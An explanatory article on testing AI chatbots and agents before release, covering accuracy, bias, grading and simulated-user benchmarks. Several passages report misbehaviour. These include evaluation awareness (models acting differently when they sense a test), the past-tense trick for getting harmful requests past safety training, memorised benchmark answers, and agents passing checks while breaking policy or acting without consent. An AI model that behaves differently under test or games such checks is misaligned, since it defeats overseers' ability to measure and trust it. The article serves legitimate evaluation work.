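# Testing AI answers for accuracy and bias before release: simulated scenarios, sensitivity analysis and third-party audits

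## What accuracy and bias tests try to show before release

Before a company releases an AI system such as a chatbot, it usually tests the system with questions or staged conversations and judges the answers. An accuracy test measures how often the answers are right. A bias test checks whether the errors tend in one direction, whether the system treats groups of people differently, or whether it favors some political opinions over others. The developer normally runs these tests, but a buyer or an outside auditor may also run them. Developers publish some of the results with the release, often in a document called a model card or system card. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, note that people deciding whether to adopt a system commonly rely on these published results and run no tests of their own.

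Suppose a city housing office wants an assistant to tell residents whether they qualify for rent support. The office puts together 1,000 test questions with known answers, and the assistant gets 920 (92%) right. The office wants to know how well the assistant will answer residents next month, and the 92% is good evidence of that only if several other things are true.

Test results before release often do not match a model's behaviour afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, calls this mismatch an "evaluation gap". In one study it cites, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. The researchers also tested them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a standard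 way of scoring. The warm models still scored about as well as more reliable models, so a buyer who compared only the scores would have missed the change.

### Where the inference can break

The test cases are the most obvious weak point. The housing office's test questions have to resemble the residents' questions, but testers often choose cases for other reasons. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the usual material as a mix of invented, handwritten and real prompts chosen for being difficult, adversarial or high in severity. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Hard cases are useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often they will happen, since a system that fails 30% of trick questions might fail 2% of ordinary ones, or 10%. NIST, the US standards institute, has a separate term, "generalized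 accuracy", for accuracy over the wider range of questions that a benchmark represents.

A test question usually includes details such as income, rent and household size, but a resident may leave out the income, misread the reply, or add a follow-up that contradicts the original question. Even small changes of wording can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who got harmful requests past models' safety training by putting them in the past tense.

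Testers also have to decide which answers were right, and they increasingly use another AI model to do this. If that model marks fluent but wrong answers as right, the 92% is too high. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that testers who automate are tempted to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

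A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is probably in a test, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to check for this in a model called Beam. Its developers had another AI model search Beam's responses for remarks about being in a test, then compared how often these appeared in safety tests and in ordinary use. The rates were about the same, except in a test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards). This is only partly reassuring because, as the report warns, the absence of such remarks does not show that the model was unaware of being tested.

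Finally, after release, the housing office may edit the assistant's instructions, its supplier may switch to a newer model, or the city may change the rules on rent support so that last month's correct answers are now wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

These faults can skew the score in opposite directions. Unusually hard questions make it too low and a lenient grader makes it too high, so a test can come close to the true figure by luck. If the office later finds that the assistant gets 92% of real questions right, that alone does not show that the test was good.

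### What counts as an accurate answer

An accurate answer is correct, complete enough for its purpose, and suitably uncertain. If a resident qualifies for rent support but has to apply within 30 days, "Yes, you qualify" is correct but incomplete, and the resident could miss the deadline and lose the money. If the city's documents contradict each other about whether students qualify, a confident answer to a student is a bad answer even if it happens to be correct.

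Some buyers write these requirements down. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires the language models that US agencies buy to be truthful when users want facts or analysis. Models must also "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (quoted in GovExec, 2025). The limit to such cases matters because an assistant that hedged every reply would be of little use, even though it would never be confidently wrong.

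Some questions, such as how much a clean river is worth, have no correct answer to compare with. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrow a method from economists who run surveys about such values. They surveyed six models and checked whether the answers fitted together as economic theory predicts: demand should fall as the price rises, and willingness to pay should respond to income and to how much of the good is on offer. Two older models failed the most basic check when the household income was $75,000. The two newest passed every theoretical check that Alexander and Kling could score, but diverged on convergent validity, which is whether different measures of the same thing agree. Alexander and Kling caution that a model whose answers are coherent enough to pass can still be wrong.

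### Three things that people call bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which is what remains after individual mistakes above and below the true value cancel out. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, traces this usage to the statistician Ronald Fisher.

According to the same review, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought a moral sense of the word "bias" to computing in 1996. They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This covers at least two kinds of harm. A system may give one group worse service, or it may describe a group in stereotyped or demeaning terms while serving everyone equally well.

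A third property is political slant, which means favouring one side's framing, arguments or conclusions on contested questions, whoever is asking. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) treats ideology as something the usual comparison between groups of people does not capture. In US procurement policy, Vought's memo also has separate principles for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

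The housing assistant shows how a good average can hide all three. Suppose the office wrote 800 of its questions in fluent English and 200 the way people write in a second language, and that half the residents in each group truly qualify.

| Residents | Questions | Answered correctly | Truly qualify | Told that they qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writers | 800 | 768 (96%) | 400 | 400 |
| Second-language writers | 200 | 152 (76%) | 100 | 64 |
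| All | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 500 | 464 |

The assistant makes 32 mistakes with the fluent writers. It wrongly turns away 16 people and wrongly encourages 16 others, so the total of 400 is still correct and there is no statistical bias. It makes 48 mistakes with the second-language writers, telling 42 qualified people that they do not qualify and wrongly encouraging 6 others. Because these errors go mostly in one direction and the errors overall fall mostly on one group, the assistant is biased in both the statistical and the moral sense. Its overall accuracy is still 92% because four fifths of the questions came from fluent writers, whom it serves well.

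The results in the table don't measure political slant. All 1,000 questions were about eligibility, so if the assistant gives only the landlords' case when a resident brings up rent control, reanalyzing the results would not reveal it.

This is a practical problem because developers often publish very little about bias. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, recent commercial releases often report only one bias result, the accuracy score from BBQ. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions about short passages to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes about social groups. A good BBQ score is some evidence about stereotyping, but very little evidence about whether people writing in a second language get worse advice on their rent.

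### What is under test, and who tests it

People use "model" and "system" loosely, but testing one is not the same as testing the other. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture that arranges them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The housing assistant is a system. It may run on the same model as thousands of other products but differ from them in its instructions, its filters and the city documents it can look up.

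Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, where a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system's developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the behaviour, which tests of the model alone might well have missed. Yet most testing is aimed at the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count of measures for responsible AI in which more than 57% targeted the model and 3% the full system.

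An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or system. An audit is more formal. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party checks whether stated information is accurate or whether an organisation meets the standards that apply to it. Audits often include evaluations. The housing office's 1,000 questions are an evaluation, and they could become part of an audit if a suitable outsider checked the results against a requirement, such as accuracy above 90% for every language group. The assistant would fail that requirement on the invented figures. According to Davis and colleagues, aerospace regulators expect an audit to have independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system calls for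 a test of the whole system. They find that much of what people call AI auditing does not meet these conditions.

The tester may be the developer, someone the developer hires, or an uninvited outsider. Sources use different terms for these testers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired auditor "external" and reserve "third-party" for those the audited organisation did not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "third-party" for ostensibly independent bodies engaged specifically to do the audit, and notes that people do not conventionally count the work of journalists and academics as audits. It is simplest to call an audit third-party if the auditor neither built nor deploys the system, and to state separately who hired and paid the auditor, since that affects how far to trust the result.

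The developer knows the most about the system but also has the most to lose from a bad result. Uninvited outsiders don't have that conflict of interest, but they often cannot see enough of the system. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that outsiders can take part in an audit before release only if the developer invites them or the law requires it. Uninvited testing therefore mostly informs the next release.

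Reuel and colleagues scored 186 of developers' release reports and 248 later sources, most from outsiders, on how much detail they gave about bias, unequal performance and five other social impacts. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of that gap is expected, because the outside sources were largely peer-reviewed papers written to report such tests, while release reports have to cover much else. The scores also measure detail, not soundness. But developers' own reports have given less detail on bias over time, and an employee of one developer told interviewers that bias was "not a priority right now".

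Testers can learn more than they would from a single score by changing parts of the test. In a simulated scenario, they vary the situation, have a script or another AI model play the user, and check how the system handles the whole conversation. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary details that should not matter, such as phrasing, and measure how much the results change. In a bias analysis, they vary who is asking, or which political side a question favours, and look for differences in the answers. In a third-party audit, an outside party checks the results against stated criteria.

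### Validity and reliability

A test is valid if it measures what the tester claims it measures, and reliable if repeating it would give much the same result. Reliability is easier to check. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the housing office could run its 1,000 questions five times. Scores of 92, 91, 92, 93 and 92% would suggest that the test is reliable. But if the office had copied all its questions from its own leaflet, the test would reliably measure how well the assistant answers leaflet questions, and might not be a valid measure of how well it answers others.

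*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) divides validity into three parts. Construct validity concerns whether a result means what people take it to mean. Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the conclusion within the study's setting, for instance whether the model could have succeeded through a shortcut. External validity concerns whether the conclusion carries over to other people, times and places, and so from the test to real use.

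The main example is a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. Suppose its predictions are accurate, and an employer rejects an applicant with a low forecast, concluding that the applicant lacks diligence. How long people stay also depends on working conditions and what other jobs are available, so an accurate forecast of retention does not measure diligence. More data of the same kind would not help, because the records fit both explanations equally well. The employer would need other evidence about diligence or would have to make a narrower claim.

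The best evidence on how often published tests meet these standards comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 articles that presented benchmarks for language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of those benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and that slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for their construct validity. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. In most cases, then, a reader cannot tell whether the reported differences between models are noise. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, and practice may have improved since. But in early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices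 for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

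## How answers are graded and error rates estimated

The housing office's 92% is an estimate, and the office could have got a different figure for the same assistant. To produce such an estimate, testers choose cases, agree on the right answers, collect the assistant's responses and grade them. They then calculate the margin of error, which is how far chance could have moved the result.

### Choosing cases and fixing the answers

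The housing office could make the test cases resemble residents' real questions by taking a random sample of last year's letters, removing the names, and keeping the spelling mistakes and missing details. The mix of writers also affects overall accuracy. Second-language writers, whom the assistant served worse, accounted for a fifth of the test questions. If they send two fifths of the actual letters, overall accuracy falls from 92% to 88%.

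Each case also needs a reference answer, which testers agree to count as correct. Two caseworkers could apply the eligibility rules separately and ask a third to settle any disagreement. They should do this before seeing the assistant's responses, because graders can mistake a fluent response for a correct one.

For longer replies, a checklist works better than a single reference answer. A good reply might have to state that the resident qualifies, give the 30-day deadline, name the right form, and avoid promising an amount. Testers must then decide how to combine the items into a score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of a company that compares AI models, describes a long-document test called GDP.pdf, in which a response passes only if it meets every item. Under that rule, if the housing assistant meets each of the four items 95% of the time and its errors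 on them are independent, only 81% of its replies pass. An office could honestly report either figure, so it should state which rule it used.

Testers should collect responses from the complete system, with its usual instructions and documents, and start a new conversation for each case so that one answer cannot affect the next. They should also record the exact model version and settings.

### Programs, experts and model graders

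The simplest way to grade is exact matching, in which a program compares the response with the reference answer. It is inexpensive to run and gives the same result every time. It suits multiple-choice questions and single numbers, but if the reference answer is "$1,250", the program may reject "1,250 dollars". In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions about the day's news to six chatbots and sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 137 of them (9%), the chatbot had found the right information but answered in a form that the program could not score.

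Human experts can recognise a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly and notice a missing caveat. They are also slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other, so testers often use them only to check a cheaper method.

The cheaper method is usually a model grader, an AI model that receives the question, the reference answer, the response and grading instructions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used one for a test of factual knowledge. For one question in the test, about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. The grader should mark "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct, "28.0" incorrect and an admission of not knowing "not attempted". Jackson and colleagues compared several models with human graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose grades agreed best with the human ones.

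For one day's questions, Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options, let the chatbots reply freely, and had three AI models grade the replies against the reference answers. All three gave the same verdict on 805 of 850 replies. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.915. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, and no person had checked them. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to have people grade a sample.

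Model graders agree less when the task is less clearly defined. Suzgun and colleagues also asked three models to assign each of the 1,497 errors to one of eight causes, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. Some of that drop is expected, since eight options leave more room for disagreement than two. Still, high agreement on whether an answer matches a reference is weak evidence that a grader can judge something vaguer, such as whether a reply was helpful.

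A model grader may also favour its own answers or those of a closely related model, which researchers call self-preference. The news audit offers a limited check. Its three graders came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose chatbots were all in the test, and one grader, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the chatbots tested. The chatbots ranked in the same order under all three graders, and switching graders never changed a chatbot's measured drop from multiple choice by more than 4 points. Self-preference was therefore probably small here. It could be larger where the grader has no reference answer, so testers in that situation would do well to use a grader from a different company.

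### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If testers know how often a grader makes mistakes, they can correct for them. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The grader passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

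Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model grader passes 900 of the housing assistant's 1,000 answers. Caseworkers regrade a sample by hand and find that the grader's sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity 0.60. The true share of correct answers is then (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%. About 862 answers were right, of which the grader passed 845, and about 138 were wrong, of which it passed 55. Without this correction, the office would have reported only 100 errors.

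The accuracy of the correction depends on the two numbers in it, and specificity is hard to measure because good systems produce few wrong answers. If the caseworkers' sample contained 50 wrong answers and the grader had rejected 30, the true specificity could plausibly be between 0.46 and 0.74. The corrected accuracy would then be between 82% and 89%, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

Testers also have to measure how often the grader makes mistakes on the particular system being tested. A second assistant might make cruder errors, and the same grader might catch 90% of them. If this assistant received the same 90% score as the first, its true accuracy would be about 91%, or 5 points higher than the first assistant's.

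### Wrong guesses and "I don't know"

Testers lose information if they mark every response right or wrong. A resident told "I'm not sure, please call the office" can call, but one given a confident wrong answer may miss a deadline. If both responses score zero, a system that guesses will score at least as well as one that answers "I'm not sure", because some guesses will be right. Developers who train for such scores therefore have a reason to encourage guessing.

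AA-Omniscience separates the two. Artificial Analysis computes three figures from its grader's verdicts:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right, including partial answers and refusals.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

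The original test in November 2025 showed why accuracy alone is not enough. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to 49%.

Newer models answer far more questions correctly but still guess often. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. These rates cover only the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, not all of its answers. Astra was second in accuracy to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about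 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the 21% that it did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

These rates come from hard, specialised questions that models answer without a search tool, so an assistant that can look up the city's rules may behave differently. A model can also achieve a low rate by refusing to answer. If it declined every question, its hallucination rate and net score would both be zero, and that net score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in 2025. Testers therefore need to see accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

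The net score also treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right answer is good, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the housing office thinks a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The office has to set the penalty for wrong answers itself, because it depends on what happens to residents who get bad advice.

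### How many cases are enough

Suppose the assistant gets 340 of 400 cases right, or 85%. With a different 400 cases, it would have scored a little higher or lower. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of cases. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/400), or about 3.5 points, so the true rate probably lies between 81.5% and 88.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

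The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but they often aren't. If the office's 400 questions consist of ten about each of 40 rules, an assistant that misunderstands one rule may get all ten wrong. At the extreme, if it always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the office has in effect tested only 40 cases, and the margin is about 11 points. More often, results within a group are only partly correlated. Statisticians then multiply the margin by √(1 + (m − 1) × correlation), where m is the group's size. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows from 3.5 points to 5.9.

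The news audit has this problem too. Each region's 25 daily questions came from 15 articles, so some questions must have shared an article, and all six chatbots answered the same set. The 12,600 responses therefore contain less information than 12,600 unrelated ones would. Suzgun and colleagues partly account for this by reporting how much the scores varied from day to day.

Asking the same 400 questions five times, as in a reliability check, narrows the margin of error less than asking 2,000 different questions would.

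Estimates for small groups have wider margins of error. The 76% for second-language writers came from 200 questions and has a margin of about 6 points, compared with 1.4 points for the 800 fluently written questions. The 20-point gap between the groups is far too large to be due to chance, but a 4-point gap could have been.

If the assistant makes no errors in 300 independent cases, its error rate may still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of getting through 300 cases without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 3/n. To claim fewer than one error in 1,000, the office would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

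Adding cases does not cure a lenient grader or easy questions. It only makes the office more certain of the wrong number.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

The audit by Suzgun and colleagues shows how much a score depends on these choices. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they took the leading articles from six BBC News services, in English (US and Canada), French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. An AI model turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions with five options each, 25 per service each day. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. The wrong options were near misses, so that a chatbot could not easily rule them out. All six chatbots had web search switched on, as they would for ordinary users.

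On average the chatbots got 88.1% right. The companies have since released newer models, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

| Chatbot | Multiple choice, all regions | Questions with a false premise (US and Canada) | False premises flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
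| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked first, also wrote the questions. Suzgun and colleagues estimate that this gave it an advantage of at most about 1 point, but it led Grok 4 by only 0.6 points.

Multiple choice overstated every chatbot's accuracy. On the one day when Suzgun and colleagues also asked for free responses, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. Stronger chatbots lost less, with Gemini 3 Pro dropping by 11 points and GPT-4o mini by 22. Lucky guesses explain only about 3 points of the gap, because a chatbot that could answer 83.6% of the questions and picked at random among five options for the rest would score 86.9%. The options probably helped in other ways too, for instance by suggesting what to search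 for. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, so multiple choice was a fair way to compare them, but it was a poor guide to how often a person who types in a question will get a wrong answer.

Accuracy also varied by region. It was between 88.9% and 91.3% in five of the regions but 79.3% in Hindi, where every chatbot did worst. Without GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere, according to *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

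The chatbots wrote and understood Hindi well, but they often searched badly. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English page that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Across all languages, 71.5% of the errors came from finding nothing useful or finding a source with different details. Part of the Hindi gap has other explanations. BBC Hindi carried more local news, which the chatbots found harder in every language. All the searches also came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the results.

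Suzgun and colleagues then tested four of the chatbots on 100 flawed questions about news stories from the US and Canada service. Each question changed one detail from its story and included an extra option, "Insufficient information to answer". One article reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation", so a chatbot that chose 53% was marked wrong.

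The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service, but between 19% and 70% on questions altered to include a false premise. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Noticing the false premise and answering correctly were somewhat separate skills. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged fewer but answered more questions correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway.

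With 100 questions each, these scores have margins of roughly 8 to 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Claude could therefore be chance, but Grok 4's lead over GPT-5 could not. The larger uncertainty is how often real users make such mistakes, which the audit did not measure. If one question in ten had a false premise, Grok 4's accuracy on US and Canadian news would fall from 96% to about 93%, and GPT-5's from 88% to about 81%. A tester who wants a single realistic error rate would have to find out what that proportion is. (How much harmless rewording changes the answers is a separate matter, for sensitivity analysis.)

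The audit's figures are probably high for news in general, because BBC articles are easy to find on the web. But the BBC restricts automated copying of its site, so companies that respect its rules were at a disadvantage. The audit did not test people, so it cannot show whether the chatbots did better or worse than a person with a search engine.

### Wrong reference answers and leaked questions

When a system's answer differs from the reference answer, the reference answer is sometimes wrong. Suzgun and colleagues found and corrected four faulty items among their 2,100, including two questions with two identical options each. They left some doubtful items unchanged. In one, an article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, but the standard figure is 4,096 km (about 2,545 miles). The two figures pointed to different options, so a chatbot that used the standard figure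 lost the point. The four corrections affected fewer than 30 of the 12,600 responses, so they barely changed the scores.

The faults were far more serious in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects that AI companies widely used to measure progress. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 older problems, with three engineers checking each one. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, and recommended that other developers do the same.

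OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected fixes that worked. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things not included in the description. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

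The 138 problems were unusually hard for o3, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. The faulty problems still number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, leaving 19% unsolved, so faulty problems could account for most of its failures. As a system improves, bad reference answers make up a growing share of its apparent errors. Testers who want to know why a good system falls short of 100% should therefore start by checking the cases it failed.

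SWE-bench Verified also had a fault that raised scores. Its problems and their solutions were on the public web, where AI companies collect training data, and a model trained on a solution can reproduce it without solving the problem. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the software's release notes in training.

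OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns about each problem, trying to draw out details they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it is unclear how many points the leak added to the models' scores.

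The simplest protection is to keep the questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that 60% of its main index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. Testers can also write questions about events that happened after the model was trained, as the news audit did. The housing office could do both by keeping its questions off its website and writing some new ones whenever the rules change.

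Testers can also look for a leak directly by comparing scores on public and private questions of the same kind, since a model that has memorised the public ones should do better on them. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models this way on AA-Omniscience and found that they averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there was no general sign of memorisation. Publishing a small sample of questions also lets outsiders check at least some of the reference answers for mistakes.

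## How a simulated scenario is built and run

The questions in the last section were complete, and the system answered each one once. To test how a system handles a less tidy conversation, testers write a scenario, have a person or, more often, another AI model play the user, and grade how the conversation ends. Researchers call the AI model playing the user a simulated user.

### Writing and grading a scenario

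Testers start with a situation and use the rules to work out what should happen. They write instructions for the simulated user that lead only to that outcome. If the instructions leave a choice open, such as which bank account to use, the simulated user may choose differently each time, and the grader may fail a correct run.

Suppose the housing office lets its assistant save draft applications, but only after asking the resident. A household of two qualifies for rent support on up to $2,600 a month, and a household of three on up to $3,200. One scenario might look like this:

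| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | Ana lives with her son and her mother and earns $2,900 a month |
| Correct outcome | Ana's record contains one draft application, for three people and $2,900, and the assistant has mentioned the 30-day deadline |
| Facts she gives at once | Her income and her son |
| Fact she gives only if asked | Her mother moved in in March |
| Goal | To find out whether she qualifies, and to apply if she does |
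| Manner and mistakes | Writes short messages; doesn't think of her mother as part of the household |
| Tools and records | The assistant can read the rules and Ana's record, and can save a draft |
| Stopping rule | Ana ends the conversation when she has her answer, or a program ends it after 15 replies |

The simulated user sees Ana's facts, goal and manner. The assistant sees only her messages, the rules and the records.

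In one run, the simulated user writes, "hi do i qualify for rent help? its me and my son, i make 2900 a month". The assistant asks whether anyone else lives in the home, and she replies, "my mum, since march". The assistant explains that a household of three can earn up to $3,200, so she qualifies. It adds that it has saved a draft application, which she must submit within 30 days. She thanks it and ends the conversation.

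A program then checks Ana's record. It finds one draft with the right household size and income, and "30 days" in the assistant's messages, so the run passes. The assistant handled the hard part well, since it would have turned Ana away if it hadn't asked its question. A test question that listed all three people would not have tested whether the assistant asks. But the assistant saved the draft without asking Ana. The program can't detect this because the record is the same whether or not she agreed, so the office needs a second check that looks for her agreement before the save.

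### What tau-bench checks and what it misses

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as reply. The agent handles customer service for an invented shop or airline, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent can read and change it through program functions. Some of these functions enforce the shop's policy, for example by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to follow the rest of the policy unaided.

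In one retail task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Her instructions describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Any sequence of steps that meets both conditions passes, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

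This check is fast and consistent, but its verdict can be wrong. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 112 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The experts disagreed with 11 verdicts, judging that eight failed runs should have passed and three passed runs should have failed. In one wrongly failed run, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the reference answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. In one wrongly passed run, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the customer to a human without returning anything. The database had not changed, and the check did not require a return.

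An agent can even pass by doing nothing. Some airline customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that gave only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Testers can catch this fault by running an empty-reply agent first, and can then require agents to explain their refusals.

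Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success, since an agent might process a return without the customer's confirmation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such problems in tau-bench runs by three models. A GPT-5 grader found at least one violation, such as breaking a policy, inventing a price or ignoring a customer's stated wish, in between 27% and 78% of the passes, depending on the model and the type of task. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that the grader had flagged and confirmed about 94–95%. This check could not reveal violations the grader had missed, which matters because GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested and had the best results.

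Violations also differ in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs with a perfect τ²-bench score. But one common violation, sending the customer a message and using a tool in the same turn, appeared in 128 of 140 runs. It breaks the test's protocol, but the customer might never notice. An office that adds a procedural check should decide which violations fail a run and which only need fixing.

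Customers' judgments may also differ from the result of the database check. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited people to play the tau-bench customers. They judged 33% of the runs that passed the check unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the runs that failed it successful. The check is therefore a poor measure of whether customers leave satisfied. Their judgments are not a better answer key, though, because a customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids.

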